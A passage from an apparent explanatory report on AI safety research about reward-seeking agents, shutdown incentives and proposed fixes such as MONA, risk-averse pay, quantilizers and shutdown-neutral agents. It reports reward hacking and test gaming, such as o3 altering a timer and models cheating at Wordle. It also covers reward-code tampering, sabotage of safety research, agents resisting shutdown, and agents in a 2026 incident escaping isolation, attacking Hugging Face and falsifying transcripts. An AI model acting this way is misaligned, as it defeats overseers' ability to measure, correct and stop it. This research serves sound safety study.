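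The agent's behavior depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the outcome served as the approval. The agent went back to hiding hints about nationality in the summary, because the frozen model responded to them. Filan says the general danger is an overseer who correctly predicts a good result but doesn't see the bad means behind it. An overseer who foresees neither gives the first step no special credit, and one who foresees both lowers its score. Lindner thinks the dangerous case is less likely than the other two, but accepts that it could arise if the approval came from a prediction market, where some traders might notice the trick and bet on its success.

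MONA can also limit performance. If the approval equals the value an expert could get by taking over after each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so it isn't limited to imitation. But it can't easily learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a surprising and brilliant move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Filan doubts that this example works, because Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it. Filan suggests that some opening moves would be harder to approve because their merit appears only about ten moves later.

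Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough. They also say that MONA removes only an incentive. If an agent has acquired a distant goal in some other way, MONA doesn't guarantee that the agent will give it up.

### Will useful agents need longer horizons?

Researchers disagree about how reassuring short episodes are. The more optimistic ones point out that every reward in training reflects a limited period. An agent in training would benefit from secretly copying itself to the internet only if the copy could raise its reward before that period ended. These periods were short in 2025, and on this view the danger depends on developers making them much longer.

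The pessimists expect developers to train agents to care about distant outcomes, because an agent that can carry out a year-long business strategy is worth more than one that can't. They reject MONA mainly because they doubt it can produce sufficiently capable agents, and they expect companies to keep trading safety for capability. They also argue that a future system that plans as people do may not need long training episodes to pursue long-term goals. A ten-year-old can pursue a thirty-year career plan without having lived for thirty years, because people can picture the results of a plan decades ahead and find them attractive now.

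The optimists reply that this shows only that long-term desires might appear by accident, which seems right. The child's example shows that a planner can care about things beyond its experience, but evolution shaped human motivation over many generations of people who lived for decades. Training in short, isolated episodes is very different, so we can't infer from the child's example how often it would produce the same kind of ambition.

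Long episodes also slow down training. In half a year, developers can run about 4,400 one-hour episodes one after another, but only six that last a month. They can run many copies at once to collect more data, but they still have to wait a month for each round's results. This gives them a reason to reward agents for predicted long-term success instead of waiting to measure it.

Such predictions could lengthen an agent's horizon while its episodes stay short. *Scheming AIs* describes a company that rewards an agent today for actions that seem likely to raise profits in the long run. If the company judges those actions well enough, the agent may earn the most reward by caring about long-term profit. MONA's approval is a signal of this kind, so it might also teach an agent to care about next year. An agent that cared about next year's profits would gain nothing by editing its score file, though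 it could still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

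## What expected-value maximisation adds

Foresight and some concern for later reward are enough for an agent to reject an exploit that its operators will notice, even if it doesn't calculate expected values. Its attitude to uncertainty starts to matter when it considers a plan for a permanent exploit, because the plan may fail, and again when it decides how much effort to put into protecting a plan that has worked.

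### The same gamble for different agents

In the earlier example, ordinary conduct was worth 45.5 steps of maximum reward. A durable plan attempted at once was worth 100 steps if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Suppose for the moment that the 45.5 is certain. An agent that maximises expected return attempts the plan if

s × 100 > 45.5

so it needs a chance of success above 45.5 per cent.

Another agent might maximise the expected square root of its return. A return of 25 is worth 5 to this agent and a return of 100 is worth 10, so the last 75 units add no more than the first 25 did. It attempts the plan if

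s × √100 > √45.5

which requires a chance of about 67 per cent. At even odds the first agent gambles and the second keeps checking invoices, although they foresee the same consequences and are equally patient.

The return from the job isn't certain, since someone might switch the agent off for an unrelated reason. The table below includes that risk, which barely changes the square-root agent's threshold at γ = 0.99. It also covers an agent that values a return R at 1 − e^(−0.05R), which approaches 1 as R grows but never reaches it.

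| Value of a return R to the agent | Chance of success needed at γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| √R | 67% | 19% |
| 1 − e^(−0.05R) | 88% | 96% |

Patience makes the first two agents much more willing to gamble, but it makes the third more cautious. A patient agent gives more weight to the later rewards from its job, and the third agent already values these nearly as much as it could value any return. The earlier result that a very patient agent would attempt a plan that fails 19 times out of 20 therefore depends on the agent being nearly risk-neutral.

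An agent so cautious that it judged each option only by its worst outcome would take the temporary exploit. In the example, the exploit always yields at least one step of maximum reward before anyone intervenes. The job yields less than that if someone shuts the agent down within the first two steps, which happens about one time in 500.

An agent will devote resources to security without limit, as Cohen and Hutter's agent with the camera does, only if it can always serve its goal a little better by doing so. An agent that only needs to be 99 per cent sure of keeping its reward has no use for another power station once it is that sure.

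### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies

People often cite a theorem from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern as a reason to expect capable agents to maximise expected value. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's preferences have to satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
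- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: its preference between two lotteries stays the same when someone mixes both with a third lottery in the same proportion.

For any such agent there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

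The theorem does not specify the utility function. If the outcomes are returns, utility can equal the return, its square root or the bounded quantity in the last row of the table. The last two are *concave*, meaning each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. An agent with a concave utility function maximises expected utility but not expected return. The theorem also allows a utility function that ignores reward.

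According to Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), agents with the bounded kind of utility satisfy all four conditions. They are therefore immune to the usual *money pumps*, series of trades in which an agent with inconsistent preferences pays for something it could have had for free. A risk-averse agent can thus be coherent without becoming risk-neutral. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real agent satisfies the conditions, and Forethought notes that maximising expected utility exactly is generally too hard to compute.

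Training is a better reason to expect risk neutrality. Standard reinforcement learning favours whatever policy has the highest average return. Over many episodes, a 50 per cent chance of 100 averages 50, which is more than a certain 45.5, so training reinforces the gamble. This pressure applies only to the gambles that come up in training. An agent that learned to take risks with points in a game may or may not be equally willing to take them when failure means permanent shutdown.

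### Paying a risk-averse agent

Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, whatever else they turn out to want. Developers would then pay them for cooperating. The recommended utility function for an AI with wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where a larger α means more aversion to risk. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, because the agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer.

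Take α = 0.01, with wealth in dollars, and an AI that sees a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If it cooperates, it sees a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promised. Taking over has a utility of almost 1, so its expected utility is about 0.5. Cooperation is better if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds for a payment x of about $394. As a wage, with the AI discounting future payments by 10 per cent a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI that was sure of payment would want more than half the universe.

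Developers would not have to hit α = 0.01 exactly. At α = 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but about $3.94 million, or a wage of about $1,000 a day, would still buy its cooperation. Too much risk aversion, however, can lead the AI to steal. Given a choice between a 51 per cent chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10, an AI with α = 0.01 cooperates, but one with α above roughly 0.07 steals. It behaves like the agent that takes the temporary exploit because the exploit gives it some reward for certain.

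No payment will prevent rebellion if the AI thinks rebellion is clearly more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Since utility never exceeds 1, a 51 per cent chance of any sum is worth at most 0.51, and an AI with a 60 per cent chance of taking over will rebel. Forethought accepts this for extremely powerful systems and hopes to make deals with weaker ones, which could then help align their successors.

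Having many copies of an AI creates a further problem. If a thousand copies of the square-root agent each take an independent 50 per cent chance of a return of 100, their total will be close to 50,000, against 45,500 if they all keep working. Copies that care about the square root of the total would therefore prefer that they all gamble, though a single copy would not gamble. Constant absolute risk aversion avoids this problem, because an agent that would reject each of several independent gambles also rejects all of them together.

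The main doubt is whether developers can train this attitude in a way that lasts. They can offer an AI a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, but they can't safely offer it control of the world. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports early experiments in which the trained caution carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to enormous stakes. An AI that already had an ambitious goal and understood the tests could choose cautiously in all of them and still gamble when it had a real opportunity.

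Ordinary training could teach the same attitude if developers tied payments to reward. For example, they could pay the AI −100 × ln(1 − R) dollars for a reward R between 0 and 1. That is $69 for a reward of 0.5, $230 for 0.9 and $461 for 0.99. With α = 0.01, the utility of each payment equals the reward. An AI with this attitude to money therefore does best by maximising expected reward, so the usual training would reinforce caution about money along with skill at the task.

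Forethought prefers real money to points that developers control. Points would be cheaper, but an AI that is cautious about points might also want something else, such as paperclips, and be willing to gamble for it. That objection doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about its reward. Such an agent might have no use for money unless it could buy reward with it.

Risk-averse AIs could also be awkward to work with. Because they care so much about avoiding the worst outcomes, one that valued human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

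### Goals with a ceiling

Satiation, as in the earlier proposal to satisfy an agent's easily met preferences, aims for a similar result by giving the agent most of what it wants at once. This suits an agent whose goal has an upper limit, but the limit alone doesn't remove the motive to act against the operators.

Suppose the invoice agent wants a return of at least 40 and places no value on anything beyond that. At half the maximum reward per step, it needs 161 steps. With a shutdown risk of 0.1 per cent per step, it has about an 85 per cent chance of lasting that long. A durable plan would reach the target if it worked, so the agent attempts it when the chance of success is above 85 per cent. That threshold is far more demanding than 45.5 per cent, but the agent would still like to eliminate the 15 per cent chance of being shut down first, because a larger return no longer matters to it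 and it can improve only its probability of reaching the target.

Raising the job's reward to 0.99 per step brings the target within reach in 52 steps, and the threshold rises to 95 per cent. This is how satiation helps. It also explains why the scheme may produce lazy agents. An agent that has already collected its 40 has no reason to do anything for reward, including its job. (Concave utility needn't have this effect. As Forethought points out, diminishing utility describes an agent's choices between gambles and implies nothing about how hard the agent will work for the next dollar.)

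*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a ceiling on reward keeps trained agents from tampering. The experiment used small grid worlds. In the main one, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It received a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less the longer it took.

The agent also had three artificial needs, to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each started at 0.5 and grew at every step until some suitable event relieved it. The total drive D was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent received the fall in its drive as extra reward:

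(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T

The middle terms cancel. The drive at the end, D_T, can't be negative, so the agent can collect at most 0.75 from its needs in an episode, even if it picks up the same key a hundred times. Discounting doesn't raise this limit.

Metoyer then gave some agents a button that reset all three needs to zero. Of the 80 agents trained with the button, 2 learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 trained from the same starting points without it. In a second task, fetching a ball from behind a locked door, none of the 20 agents with the button learned to succeed, while all 20 without it did. The ceiling did not prevent tampering, since all 80 agents with the button in the main task pressed it more than five times per episode.

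A different policy would have earned the agents more reward. An agent that ignored the task could get at most 0.75 in total. On each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked for the main task, an agent could get at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and reaching the goal. A capable planner would have done both. These agents ended up acting almost at random, and in some settings they pressed the button less often than a uniformly random agent would have.

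Metoyer offers an explanation that the experiment did not test. With the button available, near-random behaviour keeps the needs low and collects most of the 0.75, so the needs give the agent little reason to change. The frequent small rewards may also mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. A penalty of 0.01 per press raised the number of successful agents only from 1 to 3 of 20, but with a penalty of 0.1 all 20 solved the task. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 would.

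The experiment covers two simple tasks and one training algorithm, and tampering never led to shutdown. It is evidence that a ceiling on reward doesn't guarantee that training will find the intended behaviour. It doesn't show that a far-sighted agent with a capped reward would abandon its job, because such an agent would have noticed the better option. But the best policy did include some tampering when pressing the button carried no penalty. In a simplified grid, the button added only about 0.01 to 0.05 to the best return, and a penalty of 0.035 per press was enough to remove the benefit of using it.

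Another approach is to have the agent stop looking once it finds a plan that is good enough. Suppose the agent with the target of 40 accepts any plan with at least an 80 per cent chance of reaching it. The job now qualifies, and the agent doesn't need to eliminate the remaining risk. But a durable plan with a 90 per cent chance also qualifies, so the rule also has to favour ordinary ways of succeeding to make the agent choose the job.

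### Optimising less

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a way to do that. A quantilizer starts from a range of behaviour that its designers consider fairly safe, such as what human clerks would do in the invoice agent's place. It ranks those courses of action by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each by how likely the clerks would be to choose it.

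With q = 1 per cent, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as a clerk to take any given course of action. If one clerk in a million would try to seize the scoring system, the quantilizer tries at most once in 10,000 choices. An expected-utility maximiser would try every time if that plan had the highest expected utility. The limit holds even if the designers have badly misjudged the plan's value, because it depends only on how often the clerks would try it.

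The protection is weaker against common forms of cheating. If one clerk in a hundred would edit the score file, and that action ranks highest, the quantilizer edits the file every time. Small risks also add up. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per choice becomes a risk of nearly 10 per cent over a thousand independent choices. Designers can reduce both problems by raising q, but the agent then behaves more like an average clerk and is less useful.

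In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that some limit on optimisation may be unavoidable. They study objectives that score outcomes without regard to the actions that produced them. The designer can't write down everything people care about, so the agent receives a fixed substitute, or proxy. It learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

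One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a disastrous blackout.

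Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the best result a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with such a policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of competently pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal. Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a chosen safety threshold between these two levels.

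Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D is roughly the distance between the safety threshold and the second baseline, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The proxy has to pick out safe outcomes, and enough of them that the agent can achieve at least one, because most particular outcomes will be out of reach.

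The proof assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other outcome. Learning that people hate one blackout would then reveal nothing about whether they would hate the next. It also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can achieve it. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same value, but the groups must still be independent of one another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and leave other forms of generalisation to later work. This is a serious gap, because a learned reward model is meant to infer what people want in some cases from what they want in others.

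The size of the requirement also depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the lower figure is 0.01 and a is one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or some 290 megabytes. Developers train large language models on far more text than that. Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for a single outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. Describing one outcome fully may well take terabytes, but the designer only needs to pick out some safe outcome, which takes that much information only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

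Where the conditions do hold, making the agent risk-averse or capping its utility doesn't avoid the problem, because an agent that maximises the expectation of a concave or capped utility is still optimising a proxy. Keeping the agent close to its harmless starting behaviour can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a further condition, any positive amount of information is enough for some proxy and some strength of constraint to give a better result than the harmless baseline. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or choose the strength of the constraint. They also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it works, which their model excludes because it assumes a fixed objective.

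### Indifference to lifespan

The reward-seeker resists shutdown because it prefers a longer life with more reward to a shorter one with less. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing that preference through POST, which stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between lives of equal length but none between lives of different lengths, even if one contains far more reward.

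Thornley says an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. A person might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mints, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint. The person's preferences violate completeness, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply to them.

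An agent that picked at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be little use. Thornley avoids this result by pointing out that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Every possible length keeps some chance whether the agent resists or allows shutdown, so its choice only changes the odds. He also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between things it has no preference between, just as someone who doesn't mind which flavour a wheel selects won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias it.

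Together these conditions imply what he calls *neutrality*, which one of his examples illustrates. An agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

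An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible length of its life. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting whether its life is short or long, so it allows shutdown. The proof covers only agents that lose something by resisting.

By the same reasoning, a neutral invoice agent that wants reward takes the temporary exploit. In the running example, the exploit gives twice as much reward per step as the job, so it yields more for any given length of life, and the higher risk of shutdown no longer counts against it. The durable plan is no better, because it yields nothing if it fails at once and no more than the exploit over any longer life. As with a short horizon, the operators would face an agent that cheats openly and lets them switch it off.

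Agents with incomplete preferences can be vulnerable to money pumps. Thornley replies that they can protect themselves by making a plan and sticking to it, and that it matters little whether philosophers consider this rational as long as developers can train agents to do it. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and prevents it from observing or remembering its earlier choices of length. The agent's best policy is then to vary the length at random.

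*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this makes agents much less useful. Its example comes from a grid world that Cullen and colleagues used to train such agents. An agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button first. An ordinary agent presses the button when the longer game offers more coins. The neutral agent ends up in each game half the time. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 coins while the ordinary agent gets 100, and this gap grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for the length of game it played.

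The paper compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether he goes to jail or stays free, he would be richer if he hadn't paid. Thornley discusses a similar case and answers that this reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers one situation to the other. A neutral agent has no such preference, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

That answers the objection that the agent is irrational, but not the objection that it performs badly. If being crushed counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot would make no effort to avoid being crushed on the way. Performance suffers less when an agent's survival hardly affects its work, as long as other people or systems keep it running.

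Whether neutrality is worth this drawback depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the case for expecting resistance relies on strong assumptions about what agents want, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes may stop when they ask. A pure reward-seeker with positive rewards would not stop for that reason. Neutrality would be valuable in such an agent, although its operators would need another way to stop it taking quick exploits.

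## What experiments on trained systems show

Whether operators need such safeguards depends on whether training produces agents that pursue reward. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should not assume it does.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Turner's argument concerns what reward does in a common family of training methods called policy-gradient methods. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, the agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and training changes the network's weights:

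change in weights ∝ (reward − baseline) × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

The baseline is typically an average of earlier rewards. Suppose the invoice agent checks an invoice and earns 0.8 when the baseline is 0.5. Training then makes that action more likely, with a strength of 0.3. If the agent had earned 0.2, training would have made the action less likely with the same strength.

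The network doesn't need to receive the 0.8 as an input. The number only determines how strongly training reinforces the computation that led to the action, and that computation may have been entirely about invoices. If the agent never tries an action, such as editing the score file, training doesn't directly reinforce it, however much reward it would have brought.

An agent trained this way could therefore be very good at getting reward without wanting it. Under Turner's behavioural test, an agent is a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The invoice agent would qualify if it reliably chose getting a 10 in its file for no work over doing a month of accurate work for no score.

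In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient training, which doesn't give the agent a separate world model to plan with. By contrast, the idealised agent in the earlier calculations predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest, so reward is its target by construction. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. Language models are harder to classify, because developers often train them with policy-gradient methods but the models can also reason in text about what their actions will lead to.

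Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner accepts that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022. If a model already has thoughts about how to raise its reward, and those thoughts lead to more reward, training can reinforce them. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

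*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay from 2025, describes the behaviour that made many people doubt Turner's position. Earlier systems mostly found hacks by accident, while newer ones often reasoned about how they would be evaluated and then chose an action that would score well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found attempts at reward hacking in 1 to 2 per cent of task attempts by OpenAI's o3. In one attempt, o3 had to speed up a program. It first copied the reference solution's output, calling this a "cheating route" in its code comments, and later changed the time measurement so that it could record any speed.

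Turner replies that nearly all the observed hacks are reward gaming, such as writing the expected test results into a program, rather than tampering. A model whose only goal is to pass the tests would do that too. The altered timer is harder to dismiss because o3 interfered with the measurement itself, but why it did so is unclear. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training data, or seeking reward as a means to something else. Turner says that nobody knows how to test reliably which explanation is correct.

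### Models that can reach their own scores

In 2024, Denison and co-authors at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns mild cheating goes on to tamper with its reward. For *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained a Claude model on tasks that rewarded flattery, then on tasks that rewarded marking unfinished checklist items as done. Finally, they gave it access to the code that computed its reward. By Turner's count, it modified that code in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

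That is roughly one trial in 4,000, from a model that had just been rewarded for other kinds of cheating, so it is evidence against that model having a strong general drive for reward. A patient reward-seeker might also leave the code alone if it expected someone to notice a change, but there is little reason to think a 2024 model was doing that. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* draws a less comforting conclusion from the same paper, that training against easy hacks may not be enough to remove harder ones.

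*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in a setup that made reward tampering as easy as possible. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news stories in one sentence. In the main condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward. In a second condition, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In a third, the reward came from the outside measure and the model did not grade itself. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

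When Llama set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward and Llama didn't grade itself, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't. The 0.55 gap is hard to interpret because "accuracy" here meant overlap in wording with a reference summary, and a decent summary can share few words with the reference. The difference between the two gaps is more informative because only the link between grade and reward changed. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, which shows that a model can inflate its grades without giving up on the task.

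This doesn't answer Turner's objection. The experiment used REINFORCE, so whenever a model happened to write a high grade, training made high grades more likely. Training would therefore strengthen a habit of writing large numbers even if the model had no goal.

The experiment also could not show whether a model would hold back from an exploit. The paper proves that a manipulation that is always available and always yields the maximum reward beats honest work at every discount factor, so patience gives an agent no reason to refuse an exploit that carries no extra risk of shutdown.

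Anthropic's later work suggests that learning to hack can change a model in ways that have little to do with reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks where those hacks worked. The model learned to use them, and it also began to misbehave in ways its training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

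When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, it kept hacking, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. A model that cared only about reward would have had reason to sabotage a hack detector, to keep its exploits working, with or without permission to hack. A better explanation is that the model had come to treat itself as the kind of system that breaks rules, and that permission prevented this. That supports Turner's claim that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal, although a disposition to sabotage safety research is not much better than reward-seeking.

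### Threatening a model with replacement

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested how models behave when their survival appears to be at stake. The models played text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word. Each model could also browse a mock file system where the researchers had planted ways to cheat, such as a file containing the answer or source code with a bug. The researchers knew where every planted hack was, so a program could record each use without anyone having to judge the model's behaviour.

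Five models played three of the games under different instructions. The mildest instructions only told them to win. The second set promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing or making mistakes. The harshest added that another model would replace them if they lost or played too slowly. Comparing the last two comes closest to isolating the effect of the threat of replacement, because the mildest instructions also omit the promised rewards and the pressure to play fast.

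The threat made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even hacked less under the more stressful prompts, which Roth and colleagues call counterintuitive. But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because each model played only 30 games under each kind of prompt. If a model hacked in about 30 per cent of its games, the difference between two prompts would have had a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so only a change of more than about 20 points would have stood out.

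The models were also threatened with replacement for losing, whereas the argument concerns replacement for cheating. Because cheating was a way to win, an agent that valued its continued operation should have cheated more, unless it thought the cheating itself might get it replaced. The results show no sign of such a motive, but the models may not have believed the threat, or may not have expected replacement to matter to anything they were pursuing. Nobody told them that cheating would get them replaced, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would pass up an exploit for that reason.

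Other changes did affect how often models hacked. Most models hacked more as the games became harder, for example as the number of allowed guesses in Wordle fell from six to two. An agent that compares returns would do this, because a harder game lowers the value w of honest play, but so would a model that looks for another approach when it gets stuck. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but didn't eliminate them, and models hacked less when the answer file was harder to find.

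Roth and colleagues also had three models play runs of ten Wordle games with memory of the earlier games. A model often needed several games to discover the hack, but after using it once, it almost always used it again. The researchers call hacking "addictive". A plainer explanation is that the models had learned from experience that cheating went unpunished.

Across the full benchmark of 21 games, the 12 models hacked in an average of 17.2 per cent of runs, from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. These figures mix deliberate cheating with less clear cases. The prompts allowed models to use the file system but often didn't specify which files were off limits, so a model might open the answer file while exploring. In one Wordle game, Gemini decided not to exploit a bug because that would break the rules, then searched for where the game stored the secret word.

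### Whether choices are consistent

The calculations also assume an agent that weighs outcomes by their probability and discounts delay at a steady rate. Mazeika et al. (2025, *Utility Engineering*) looked for this kind of consistency in language models. They repeatedly asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred and fitted a utility to each outcome from its answers. They then asked about lotteries. If a model maximises expected utility, an even chance of two outcomes should have a utility halfway between theirs. Larger models came closer to this, and their preferences contained fewer cycles.

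This is some evidence for orderly preferences, but not for a preference for reward. The outcomes were mostly one-sentence descriptions of events in the world, and the model gave up nothing by choosing between them. The method also forces a choice, so it can record a preference where the model has none. And because the utilities came from the model's own answers, a good fit doesn't show whether the model would be risk-neutral about return. The square-root agent, which rejects gambles that a risk-neutral agent accepts, would pass the same test.

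The result on delay matters more for a durable plan. When GPT-4o chose between money now and more money later, a hyperbolic curve fitted its answers better than the exponential one that γ describes. In one common form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward t days away has the weight

1/(1 + kt)

Suppose an agent with k = 0.1 can get a reward of 1 from a quick exploit or 3 from a lasting one thirty days later. If the quick exploit is available today, the lasting one is worth only 3/4 = 0.75 to the agent, so it takes the quick one. If both are sixty days further off, they are worth 1/7 ≈ 0.14 and 3/10 = 0.30, so the agent plans to wait for the lasting one, but it would abandon that plan once the quick one was close enough. With a constant γ, the passage of time alone never reverses the preference. GPT-4o's answers to questions about money don't show that it would discount its own reward this way,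 but they are a reason not to assume that a single γ describes a trained model.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The intrusion of July 2026 gives a much richer record of what capable agents do when trying to pass a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

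OpenAI had given the agents a security benchmark in which each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

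Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and received full marks, since OpenAI did not check transcripts for how the string was obtained. But the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a string obtained this way. So agents on the board spent days looking for ways to make an illegitimate result look legitimate. They also warned newcomers not to look at the string for their own task, because the transcript would show that they had seen it.

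The agents falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, all of these entries were small tests. The agents' attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort, as they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked.

An AI system classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several:

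| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, but the overall pattern matches the rest of the record, in which agents put enormous effort into the scorer and rather little into the task once they thought the task was impossible.

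This behaviour is closer to that of Turner's reward optimizer than hard-coding test results is, because the agents were trying to get a passing score without completing the task. It still isn't conclusive, because their instructions also defined success as a passing score, so an agent that had learned to satisfy instructions by any means might do the same. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

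Some agents also gave up their own chances of success to help the group learn about the scorer. The group needed members to run experiments that could crash or end their own runs, and agents recruited others with little budget left. Some volunteers arranged for information to reach the group after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, when it could no longer help the volunteers themselves.

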